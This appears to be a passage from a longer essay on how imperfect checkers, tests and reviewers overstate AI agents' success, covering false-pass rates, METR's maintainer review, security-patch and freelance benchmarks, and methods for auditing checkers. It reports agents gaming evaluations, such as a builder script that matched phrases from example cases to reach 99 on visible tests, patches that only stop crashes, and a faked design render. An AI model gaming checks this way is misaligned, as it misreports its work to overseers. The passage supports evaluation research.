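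A better model's accepted work can be more accurate even when its β is higher. Suppose the shop replaces an agent that gets 300 of 1,000 refunds right with one that gets 750 right, and β rises from 0.12 to 0.55. Failures fall from 700 to 250, but false passes rise from 84 to about 138. With s at 0.95, the share of accepted refunds that are right still improves, from 77% to 84%. Stroebl and colleagues could likewise find that weaker models did worse because they measured false passes as a share of accepted answers, not of failures. A shop can't assume that the β it measured for last year's agent holds for this year's.

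A stronger checker helps, but it adds cost. On 200 harder competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model got 39% wrong. β was 0.42 with gpt-4o-mini as checker and about 0.05 with gpt-4.1, but gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers. Rajput and colleagues conclude that removing the false passes uses up the savings the cascade was meant to provide.

That seems to underrate the stronger checker. Because 39% of the answers were wrong, even a perfect checker would have rejected that many. Of the 46 in every 100 answers that gpt-4.1 rejected, about 37 were wrong and 9 were right, so it rejected roughly 15% of the right answers. At a β of 0.42, the cheap checker would catch only about 23 of the 39 wrong answers, and part of its saving came from delivering the other 16. Calling a stronger checker on every answer does cost more, but much of the rise in rejections comes from catching wrong answers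 that the cheap checker had let through.

### A bound on the errors that training can remove

Rajput and colleagues also ask what would happen if the training worked. Let q₀ be the cheap model's error rate before training, β₀ the checker's false-pass rate at that point, and ε∞ the share of delivered answers that are still wrong after many rounds. Their bound is:

ε∞ ≲ q₀β₀

The symbol ≲ means "at most roughly", and q₀β₀ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted at the start. The training data contain only corrections of rejected answers, so they don't directly correct the accepted errors. For the refund agent, the bound is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, or 135 requests in 1,000. Training could in principle remove the other 165 failures and leave the 135 unchanged.

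The remaining error can be lower than the bound because learning to fix one mistake may also fix a similar one that the checker missed. If each unit of caught error that training removes also takes away γ units of missed error, then:

ε∞ = q₀β₀ − γq₀(1 − β₀)

With γ = 0.2, the refund agent would end with about 102 wrong refunds in 1,000 instead of 135. The derivation assumes that the checker's blind spots and the mix of tasks stay fixed, and that errors in the expensive model's corrections fade away. Reusing accepted answers as training examples can invalidate the bound, because the model then learns from its own undetected mistakes.

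The evidence for the bound is thin. In a simulation with an artificial classification task, the bound was 33%, the remaining error was 25%, and the checker's own figure was under 5%. But Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design makes some remaining error almost inevitable. They could not test the bound on real language models, because their training never improved one. Every expensive model they tried as a teacher made the cheap models worse, until some could no longer produce answers in the right format.

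The measured results are also limited to mathematics problems with short answers and to models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small. A current model checking refunds might have a much lower β, or a higher one if the agent has improved faster than the checker. Either way, the shop can't calculate the bound from its pass rate, because the bound depends on β₀, which can't be measured with the checker alone.

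### Scoring well on the visible examples

A system can also fit its checker because its developer worked to raise the checker's score. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, for jobs such as translating scientific papers or analysing databases. Each builder received two example cases and could submit its work for scoring on them up to ten times. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases the builder had never seen.

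Five builders each attempted ten such jobs, for 50 runs in total. Eleven runs ended with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. All 50 runs averaged 11.2 on the unseen cases, so a high score on the visible cases did not indicate a better agent.

One builder, running on Qwen3.6, wrote a 2,073-line script for analysing databases that never called a language model. The script looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for those requests. Over ten rounds, its score rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. The final feedback on one example included the criticism that the dashboard switched between fixed panels instead of using the data, but the example still scored 92. The script failed all six unseen cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second.

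Fitting the examples explains only part of the gap between visible and unseen cases. Of the 270 runs on unseen cases for which Wang and colleagues had full records, 58% produced no valid result, mostly because the agent crashed, stopped with an error or ran out of time. In a further trial with another builder, they allowed two and a half times as long per case and changed some other conditions. The average score was 31.5 on the unseen cases and 70.3 on the visible ones. Seeing examples helped on the two jobs where the researchers varied the number. Builders that saw none did much worse, but four examples brought no gain over two.

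A language model scored most of this work, and most pairings of builder and job had only one attempt. The unseen cases were designed to cover requirements that the visible ones left out, so some drop was to be expected.

That last objection doesn't apply to another part of the study, in which builders improved existing agents on established benchmarks, because the visible and unseen tasks came from the same pool. Each builder could submit up to five versions, and the researchers kept the one with the best score on the visible tasks. The kept versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Part of the gap arose because some builders had written instructions for particular visible tasks. Selection also contributed, because in 19 of the 25 runs the kept version led the runner-up by no more than one solved task, a margin that luck alone could easily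 produce.

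## How often experts reject work that passed the tests

Hidden tests exposed agents that had only fitted the visible examples, but hidden tests are also programs written in advance. In open-source software, developers called maintainers read each proposed change, or *patch*, and decide whether to merge it into the project or send it back. Because maintainers have little time, benchmarks of coding agents use tests instead. Researchers can measure what the tests miss by asking maintainers to judge patches that have already passed.

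### Maintainers review what the tests accepted

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published such a comparison in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source projects. A patch succeeds on the benchmark if it passes tests written by the human developers who wrote the original fix.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

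For the main analysis, the researchers sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and counted every other patch as rejected. They uploaded each passing patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. They gave their main reason for any rejection. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written the patch. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

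The patches included 47 that were written by human developers and that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected ones were probably close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way there.

To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. After the adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it.

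These two gaps are enough to work out the approximate averages behind them. Let A be the share of issues on which a patch passed the tests and M the share on which maintainers accepted it:

A − M = 34.9

A − M/0.68 = 24.2

The two equations give an A of about 58% and an M of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers rejected about 61% of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment lowers this to about 42%, which METR describes as "roughly half".

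If the maintainers' unadjusted verdicts are correct, the same figures imply that the tests accepted about 45% of the failures. This false-pass rate, β, is the same as the invented refund checker's. With the adjusted verdicts, β is about 36%.

### What the adjustment assumes

Suppose an experienced clerk at the shop reviews the 800 refunds that the checker accepted, of which 665 are right and 135 wrong. She also reviews some old refunds known to be right and approves only 80% of them. If she is equally strict with the agent's work and catches every wrong refund, she approves 532 of the 800, or 66.5%. Dividing by 0.8 gives 83%, the true share of accepted refunds that are right.

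If she also approves 27 of the 135 wrong refunds, her approval rate rises to 70% and the adjusted figure to 87%. That is too high, because the division corrects only for good work that a reviewer rejects and ignores bad work that she accepts. In effect, METR treats the maintainers as a checker with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a false-pass rate of zero. If they approve some bad patches, the real gap is wider than 24.2 points.

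Other errors could narrow the gap. The human patches are already part of the projects, so a maintainer may have recognised some and accepted them for that reason. The 68% would then be too high and the adjustment too small. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. Using those two values instead gives a gap of about 16 or 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty, but it isn't large enough to remove the gap.

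A further assumption is that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%), and correcting for this rate made little difference to the results. However, METR did not choose the patches at random, and one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. At that rate, the unadjusted gap would shrink by about eight points, to 27 points.

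In the refund example, 35 of the checker's 200 rejections (17.5%) are wrong. If the shop reviewed only the accepted refunds and counted the rejected ones as failures, it would put the agent's success rate at 66.5% instead of 70%, even if the reviewer made no mistakes.

### Why the maintainers said no

Some rejections concerned only code quality, such as verbose code or code that did not follow the project's conventions. In more serious cases, patches broke other code in the project or did not correctly resolve the issue, although they had passed its tests.

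The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. On many issues where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus's patches failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

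METR tried a looser standard to see whether maintainers' objections to minor details explained the gap. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, as about 85% of the human patches were. After METR adjusted for the human patches, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

There is much less evidence on whether the gap is growing. The models improved by 9.6 points a year less on maintainers' decisions than on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap shrank. METR treats the result as only suggestive.

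The researchers also estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Both values are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the researchers had to extrapolate beyond it.

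### An earlier study of larger patches

METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025. It gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two mature projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, that had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its runs (±19 points). The researchers then read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

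Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four included too few tests of their own, three had faulty documentation, and one lacked part of the required functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

The two studies differ too much to compare directly. In the earlier one, the researchers judged the patches themselves and counted missing tests as a fault, whereas the later study asked maintainers to ignore missing tests. The human patches in the earlier study also changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later one. The earlier study also estimates repair time, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't provide.

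### Security patches that stop the crash

Maintainers also express their judgments in the tests they write when they fix a bug. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used such tests to grade agents' patches for 112 historical bugs in 84 open-source projects. No maintainer had to read the patches, so the researchers could grade hundreds of them in the same way.

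Many benchmarks for security patches run a *proof of concept*, an input known to crash the program, and accept a patch if the crash no longer happens. Le and colleagues show how this check can accept a bad patch, using a bug in PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two limits. The call range(9.9, []) crashed because the code treated a non-text input as text. PHP's developers corrected the faulty condition. An alternative patch that raises an error unless both inputs are text also stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it breaks valid calls such as range(9.9, '0'), which mixes a number with text. This patch fails only the test that the developers added with their fix.

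The researchers ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the maintainers' tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed those tests | β of the crash check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% | 75% |

The last column follows from their counts. Opus 4.7 failed the maintainers' tests on 44 bugs, and its patches stopped the crash in 33 of them. As the models improved, a crash-stopping patch became more likely to be right, but the crash check caught a smaller share of the failures. Rajput and colleagues' figures for mathematics problems are consistent with the same combination. A benchmark that checked only for crashes would suggest that Opus 4.7 had fixed nearly all the bugs, when about four in ten remained unfixed.

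The projects' existing tests do little to close this gap, since all three models passed them on about 95% of the bugs or more.

Extra help also raised the agent's crash score more than its pass rate on the maintainers' tests. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ cases in which it stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%. Its pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. For Go bugs, showing the agent a short program that triggered the fault raised the crash score from 69% to 95% and the pass rate from 42% to 48%.

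However, a maintainer's test is no substitute for the maintainer's judgment, because any test written in advance can reject a valid fix or miss a fault. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. In one case, an agent fixed the bug correctly but edited a test file that the developers had also changed. The harness could not apply the developers' version and recorded a failure, so the researchers now restore such files before grading.

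Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. The claim seems too strong for the PHP example, where some users would accept an error message instead of a crash. It is more convincing when the underlying weakness remains and an attacker can reach it another way.

*PatchBench* (2026) tests newer models on vulnerabilities whose real fix lies away from the code named in the crash report, so an agent can't find the right place from the report alone. It checks whether the patch stops the crash and whether the patched program produces the right values, and it runs unit tests where possible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, stopped the crash in 97.2% of cases but fully solved 59.2%. Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, stopped it in 97.7% and fully solved 56.8%. So about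 40% of the patches that stopped the crash were inadequate. The share would probably be lower for ordinary bugs, because the selection favours cases where a superficial fix fails.

### Would a client accept the work?

Work outside software often has no tests to pass. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often agents complete freelance projects to a professional standard. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, the benchmark has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

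Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. Three trained evaluators independently judge whether the agent's deliverable satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which a majority of evaluators decide that it does.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These newer models were still the top three on the leaderboard in late July 2026. Better models account for only part of this rise, because the researchers also gave the agents better tools and raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

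Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge, an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the new one. The researchers tuned its threshold on four earlier agents so that it accepted about 3% of their work, as people had. They then applied it to two other models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that people accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the share that people accepted.

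Even if the judge accepted every deliverable that people had accepted, at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects and 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed were false passes. A β of about 12% is enough to cause such high shares, because so few projects succeeded. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it can help compare models but not estimate how many projects a client would accept.

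One GPT-5.5 project shows how such a judge can go wrong. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The agent built a crude 3D model with no textures, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the model in design software, which current agents are still weak at operating.

One weakness of the human verdicts is that they have no baseline like METR's 47 human patches. Nobody commissioned a second professional for each project to see how often evaluators would judge that person's work to be as good as the first professional's. If evaluators did so only 60% of the time, the same adjustment would raise Fable 5's score from 15.8% to 26%.

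Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but evaluators can agree that often by chance when almost all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the deliverables would agree on about 94% of them. The figure would be more informative if it covered only the projects that at least one evaluator had accepted.

### Revision, taste and newer models

Agents in METR's March study had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches, and it expects better prompting to remove many of the faults. Its earlier estimate of 26 minutes of repair work suggests that many rejected patches are close to usable. But when a patch passes every test, nothing prompts another attempt until a person notices the fault.

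Automatic criticism can supply some of the missing feedback. In the newer freelance results, a second agent, acting as a demanding client, reviewed each deliverable, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the work but doesn't report by how much. People still rejected at least 84% of the projects.

Disagreements between reviewers affect small comparisons more than the overall result. Only one maintainer judged each patch in the March study, and Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest figure may reflect a strict project, a strict maintainer or a different mix of issues, and the data can't separate these. Still, the tests passed more patches than the maintainers did in all three projects.

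Whether the maintainers ask for too much depends on who will use the code. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon won't care about a project's naming conventions, and METR notes that large, mature projects have unusually high standards. Maintainers have to work with a patch for years, so they value readable code. But no user benefits from a patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else. Evaluators could report two acceptance rates, one for patches that work and one for patches that are also fit to merge.

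The models' age is a stronger reason to be cautious about applying the March figures to current agents. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, made a related point on X. He said that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. Freelance scores rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year, which supports his point.

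In 2026, there was still a large gap between the results of a weak check and a stricter one for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on security bugs. These results come from tests rather than live reviewers, so they don't show how many of the newer models' patches a maintainer would merge.

The newest models also fell short when people judged them on tasks from their own jobs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the rubric on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met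 the standard for an employee.

An average rubric score of this kind can be high even if no piece of work is acceptable. An agent that meets two of every three requirements for a refund might complete none of the 1,000 requests correctly. Epoch's tasks also depend on knowing how the institute works, whereas a freelance brief mostly spells out the context a worker needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that agents could take over a whole job, because the index's projects are well defined and largely self-contained.

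## Testing the checker with known right and wrong answers

Maintainers and trained evaluators find a checker's mistakes only after an agent has produced the work, and they need time to judge each piece of work. The checker's owner can find many of the same mistakes earlier, without running an agent, by giving the checker submissions whose correct verdicts she already knows and looking for any it gets wrong.

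### Five cases and the errors they expose

| Submission | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer, which the task's author knows to be right | Accept | A task, checker or test environment so broken that right work fails |
| A right answer reached another way | Accept | False fails, because the checker insists on one author's route, wording or format |
| An empty submission | Reject | False passes for doing nothing |
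| A partial answer | Reject | False passes, because nothing checks one of the requirements |
| The reference answer with its key fact corrupted | Reject | False passes, because the checker looks at form and not content |

A rejection should count only if it is for the right reason, since a checker that crashed on every submission would get the last three cases right. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of coding tasks in a networked game engine, requires the unfinished starting project to fail because the behaviours that the task's author removed are missing, not because the setup is broken.

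Two more tests take little effort. The owner can submit the same case several times, because a model judge may change its verdict. She can also alter one of the checker's own checks and see whether any case now gets a different verdict. If none does, her cases don't test that check. *VerifierBench* (2026) keeps a task only if its test cases detect every planted change of this kind. Its 222 tasks cover 1,410 combinations of task and change.

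### The refund checker's results

Suppose the refund checker is a program that reads the shop's own database. It accepts a run if the order shows one refund, marked "processed", for the price of the item, and if the agent's last message gives the amount, the card and an arrival date. The shop tests it on the $48 kettle:

| Submission | Right verdict | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One $48 refund to the card, with a correct message | Accept | Accept |
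| The same refund and message, after the agent has looked up the order twice | Accept | Accept |
| Nothing done | Reject | Reject |
| Refund paid, but no arrival date in the message | Reject | Reject |
| Shop database correct, but $96 paid out in the payment provider's ledger | Reject | **Accept** |
| Refund correct, but the toaster also marked as returned | Reject | **Accept** |
| Kettle delivered 45 days ago, refund paid | Reject | **Accept** |
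| Kettle delivered 45 days ago, refund properly refused | Accept | **Reject** |

The checker accepts three of the five wrong submissions, but that 60% depends on which submissions the shop chose to test. If the shop added ten more wrong submissions that do nothing, the same checker would reject them all and the figure would fall to 3 in 15. The false-pass rate, β, depends instead on how often each fault occurs in real runs.

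For that, the shop needs the 300 failures counted earlier: 150 wrong end states, 40 forbidden side effects, 50 refunds that the agent should have refused and 60 faulty messages. Suppose 45 of the wrong end states are visible only in the payment provider's ledger, and the checker catches the other 105 and all the faulty messages. It then accepts 45 + 40 + 50 = 135 failures, which gives the familiar β of 0.45. Suppose also that its 35 false fails are all proper refusals. The 170 wrong verdicts then come from three gaps in the program:

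| Gap in the checker | Wrong verdicts in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't apply the 30-day rule | 50 false passes and 35 false fails |
| It doesn't read the payment provider's ledger | 45 false passes |
| It doesn't compare the rest of the database with its earlier state | 40 false passes |

The test cases reveal gaps in the checker, and counting the wrong verdicts each gap causes shows which to close first. Adding the 30-day rule would correct half the wrong verdicts, raising s to 1 and lowering β to 0.28. The counts have to come from people's verdicts on real runs, which a later audit can supply.

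Repairing the checker could introduce a new error. If the shop's checker passed the agent on every late request in which no money moved, an agent that ignored the customer would pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found this fault in τ-bench, as they report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the benchmark counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%. So the shop should test the empty answer on the late kettle request as well as the recent one, and rerun all its test cases after each repair.

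### Corrupting one number

Many developers test a checker only on the reference answer. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can establish little. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation and training data. They used coding models to generate 603 checkers for office work in fields such as finance, law and engineering, and all 603 gave the reference answer full marks.

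The researchers then changed the most important number in the reference document for each of 38 tasks, an error that would make the document useless to a client. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 detected the wrong number but deducted only 0.4% to 10.7% of the score.

The small deductions come from averaging. Suppose a checker tests n items, gives item i a weight wᵢ, and sets xᵢ to 1 if the item is right and 0 if it is wrong. With weights that add up to 1:

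score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If only item j is wrong, the score is 1 − wⱼ, where wⱼ is that item's weight, however serious the error. A refund rubric with 20 equally weighted items would give 95% to an agent that refunded $480 instead of $48 and did everything else correctly.

Shi and colleagues recommend a *hard gate*, a condition that fails the whole work if any essential fact is wrong. The formula multiplies the average by g, which is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise. The $480 refund then scores zero, while an agent that gets the amount right can still earn partial credit for the rest.

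A gate would help only with the 13 checkers that detected the error, because the other 25 had no item that responded to the corrupted number. A user who insisted on a perfect score would also have caught 13 of the 38 corrupted documents. Missing or ineffective checks, which accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, were therefore a larger problem than averaging.

Gates can also be too coarse to show partial progress. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker ones scored 1, which Shi and colleagues call a ranking inversion. The weaker models may have done this task better, but a score of 0 or 1 doesn't show how close the leading model came.

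The reference answer is still worth submitting, particularly to a model judge. One judge gave the perfect reference for a financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the judge's input had dropped the charts. With the charts restored, the reference scored 0.98, and the judge caught another model's chart that showed a loss as a gain. Submitting the same output repeatedly can also reveal inconsistent scoring. Scale's production judge gave three identical copies of one output 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

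Scale has a commercial interest in this result, since the article recommends the company's own way of building checkers. The article also doesn't explain how Scale chose the 38 tasks, so the result calls for some caution. Zero out of 38 is statistically compatible with a detection rate of up to about 9% on similar tasks. Even 9% would be poor, but checkers for other kinds of work may do much better.

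*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) first tested such checkers on conspicuous corruptions, which they rejected. Easy corruptions can make a checker look more reliable than it is, so the researchers built a harder set with subtler errors, such as several numbers shifted together. The checkers accepted 3 of the 800 cases labelled invalid (0.38%) and rejected 6 of the 400 labelled valid (1.5%). These rates are provisional and apply to the planted errors. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

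### Counting only counterexamples that someone has run

A person or model reading a checker's code can suspect a fault where none exists. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts a defect as confirmed only when the researchers have built a submission that exploits it, run the real checker on that submission and received the wrong verdict. They were developing a system that writes checkers automatically and needed to know which benchmarks' verdicts they could trust for comparison.

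Their audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, shows how much this rule removes. A model read about 43,000 lines of checking code for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each report, treating any doubt as a refutation, and 158 survived. The researchers could turn 70 of these into submissions and run them. The checker gave the predicted wrong verdict in 36 cases and the right one in two. One submission failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because even the reference answer did not get full marks in the researchers' environment.

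The 36 confirmed faults affect 27 of the 82 tasks. One checker for a data-processing job compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another checker, for a statistical analysis of survival times, searches the agent's program for certain phrases but never runs it, and accepts random numbers as survival times.

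Including the surviving suspicions that nobody confirmed raises the number of affected tasks from 27 to 62. The true number is probably well above 27, because 36 of the 38 conclusive tests confirmed the suspicion. But the suspected faults that are easiest to test may also be the most likely to be real, so we can't assume that the rest would be confirmed at the same rate.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues took the reference patches from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, and removed one *hunk* (a block of neighbouring changes) at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the resulting patches still received full marks. Removing a single line gave full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of them the line was only a comment or documentation, so the researchers report the hunk figure. They regard a patch missing a hunk as incomplete by definition, though some of the missing hunks may have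 been harmless too.

On Terminal-Bench, they cut short the reference script or damaged its output in 133 ways, and the benchmark's tests accepted 44 of the results. Inspection showed that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a printed message. Without that inspection, they would have reported 44 false passes instead of 10.

The part of the audit closest to the refund example covers 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. The researchers made near misses by removing one required step from the reference answer or slightly changing one value:

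| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The checker judges every test case correctly | 89 |
| It rejects an empty submission but accepts at least one near miss | 33 |
| Its database comparison accepts an empty submission | 24 |

In the middle group, the checker caught an average of 53% of each task's near misses. The last group consists entirely of airline tasks. Their reference answers change nothing in the database, and 23 of the 24 tasks have no other check that counts. The fault that Zhu and colleagues reported in the original benchmark in 2025 therefore remains in its successor. The checker did not reject any right answer that only added harmless steps.

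Model judges rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones. MCP-Atlas uses one judge for 500 tasks that require outside tools. When the judge scored the same answer twice at temperature 0, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

The benchmarks' official checkers were more often too lenient than too strict. The checkers that Veritas generated were too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. Scale's generated checkers accepted every reference solution. Veritas's checkers may be stricter because Veritas has to generate them without access to the reference solution, so they may require things the solution doesn't contain.

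None of these shares is a false-pass rate. The tests for 34% of DeepSWE's tasks accept some incomplete patch, but the tests may accept a smaller share of agents' failures, because agents may rarely make those particular omissions. An agent trained against the tests could make them more often, since training rewards whatever the tests accept.

### A faulty task or a faulty check

When a test case gets the wrong verdict, the problem may be in the task rather than the check. Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on this distinction. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if the check accepts a run exactly when the agent has solved the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

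KernelBench's check overstated the share of correct graphics-chip programs by about 31 percentage points because it tests them on random numbers but never varies the shape of the data. SWE-Lancer had a faulty task setup that left its test files within the agent's reach. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at Berkeley obtained near-perfect scores on several benchmarks without solving any tasks.

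If a check is faulty, the evaluator can correct it and regrade the saved runs. If the instructions were wrong or incomplete, the evaluator has to fix them and run the agents again, because the agents were working towards the wrong goal.

It isn't always clear whether the task or the check is at fault. Zhu and colleagues use the empty airline submission as their example of a faulty task, but their checklist also counts it against the check. Under the shop's definition of a proper refusal, the fault is in the check. Asking for a refund on a 45-day-old kettle is a good task, but the agent has to tell the customer why the answer is no, and a check that ignores the message can't distinguish a refusal from silence.

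### Auditing a benchmark by its failures

Constructed cases reveal only the faults that their author thought of. OpenAI instead started from real failed attempts. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), it selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised.

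They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task never specified. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task didn't describe. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Another 5.1% had other faults.

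Either naming the function in the task or removing the name from the tests would repair the get_annotation fault. The fault also gives an advantage to models trained on the original fix. In a similar Django task, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about the parameter from Django's release notes. An overly strict test can therefore fail a sound solution and pass one that relies on memorized information.

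OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives a lower, earlier estimate of 5–10% for the error rate.

A sample of recorded failures also can't show how many false passes there were, meaning failed runs that the checker scored as successes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which audits 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, acknowledges this limit. Its reviewers first decide whether the agent failed, the checker was wrong, the task was broken or the evidence was insufficient. Their results can be used to estimate how many recorded failures were really successes.

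In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. By the time OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes three stages:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
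2. Investigating agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code. A researcher then made the final judgment and classed 200 tasks as broken, 27.4% of the benchmark.
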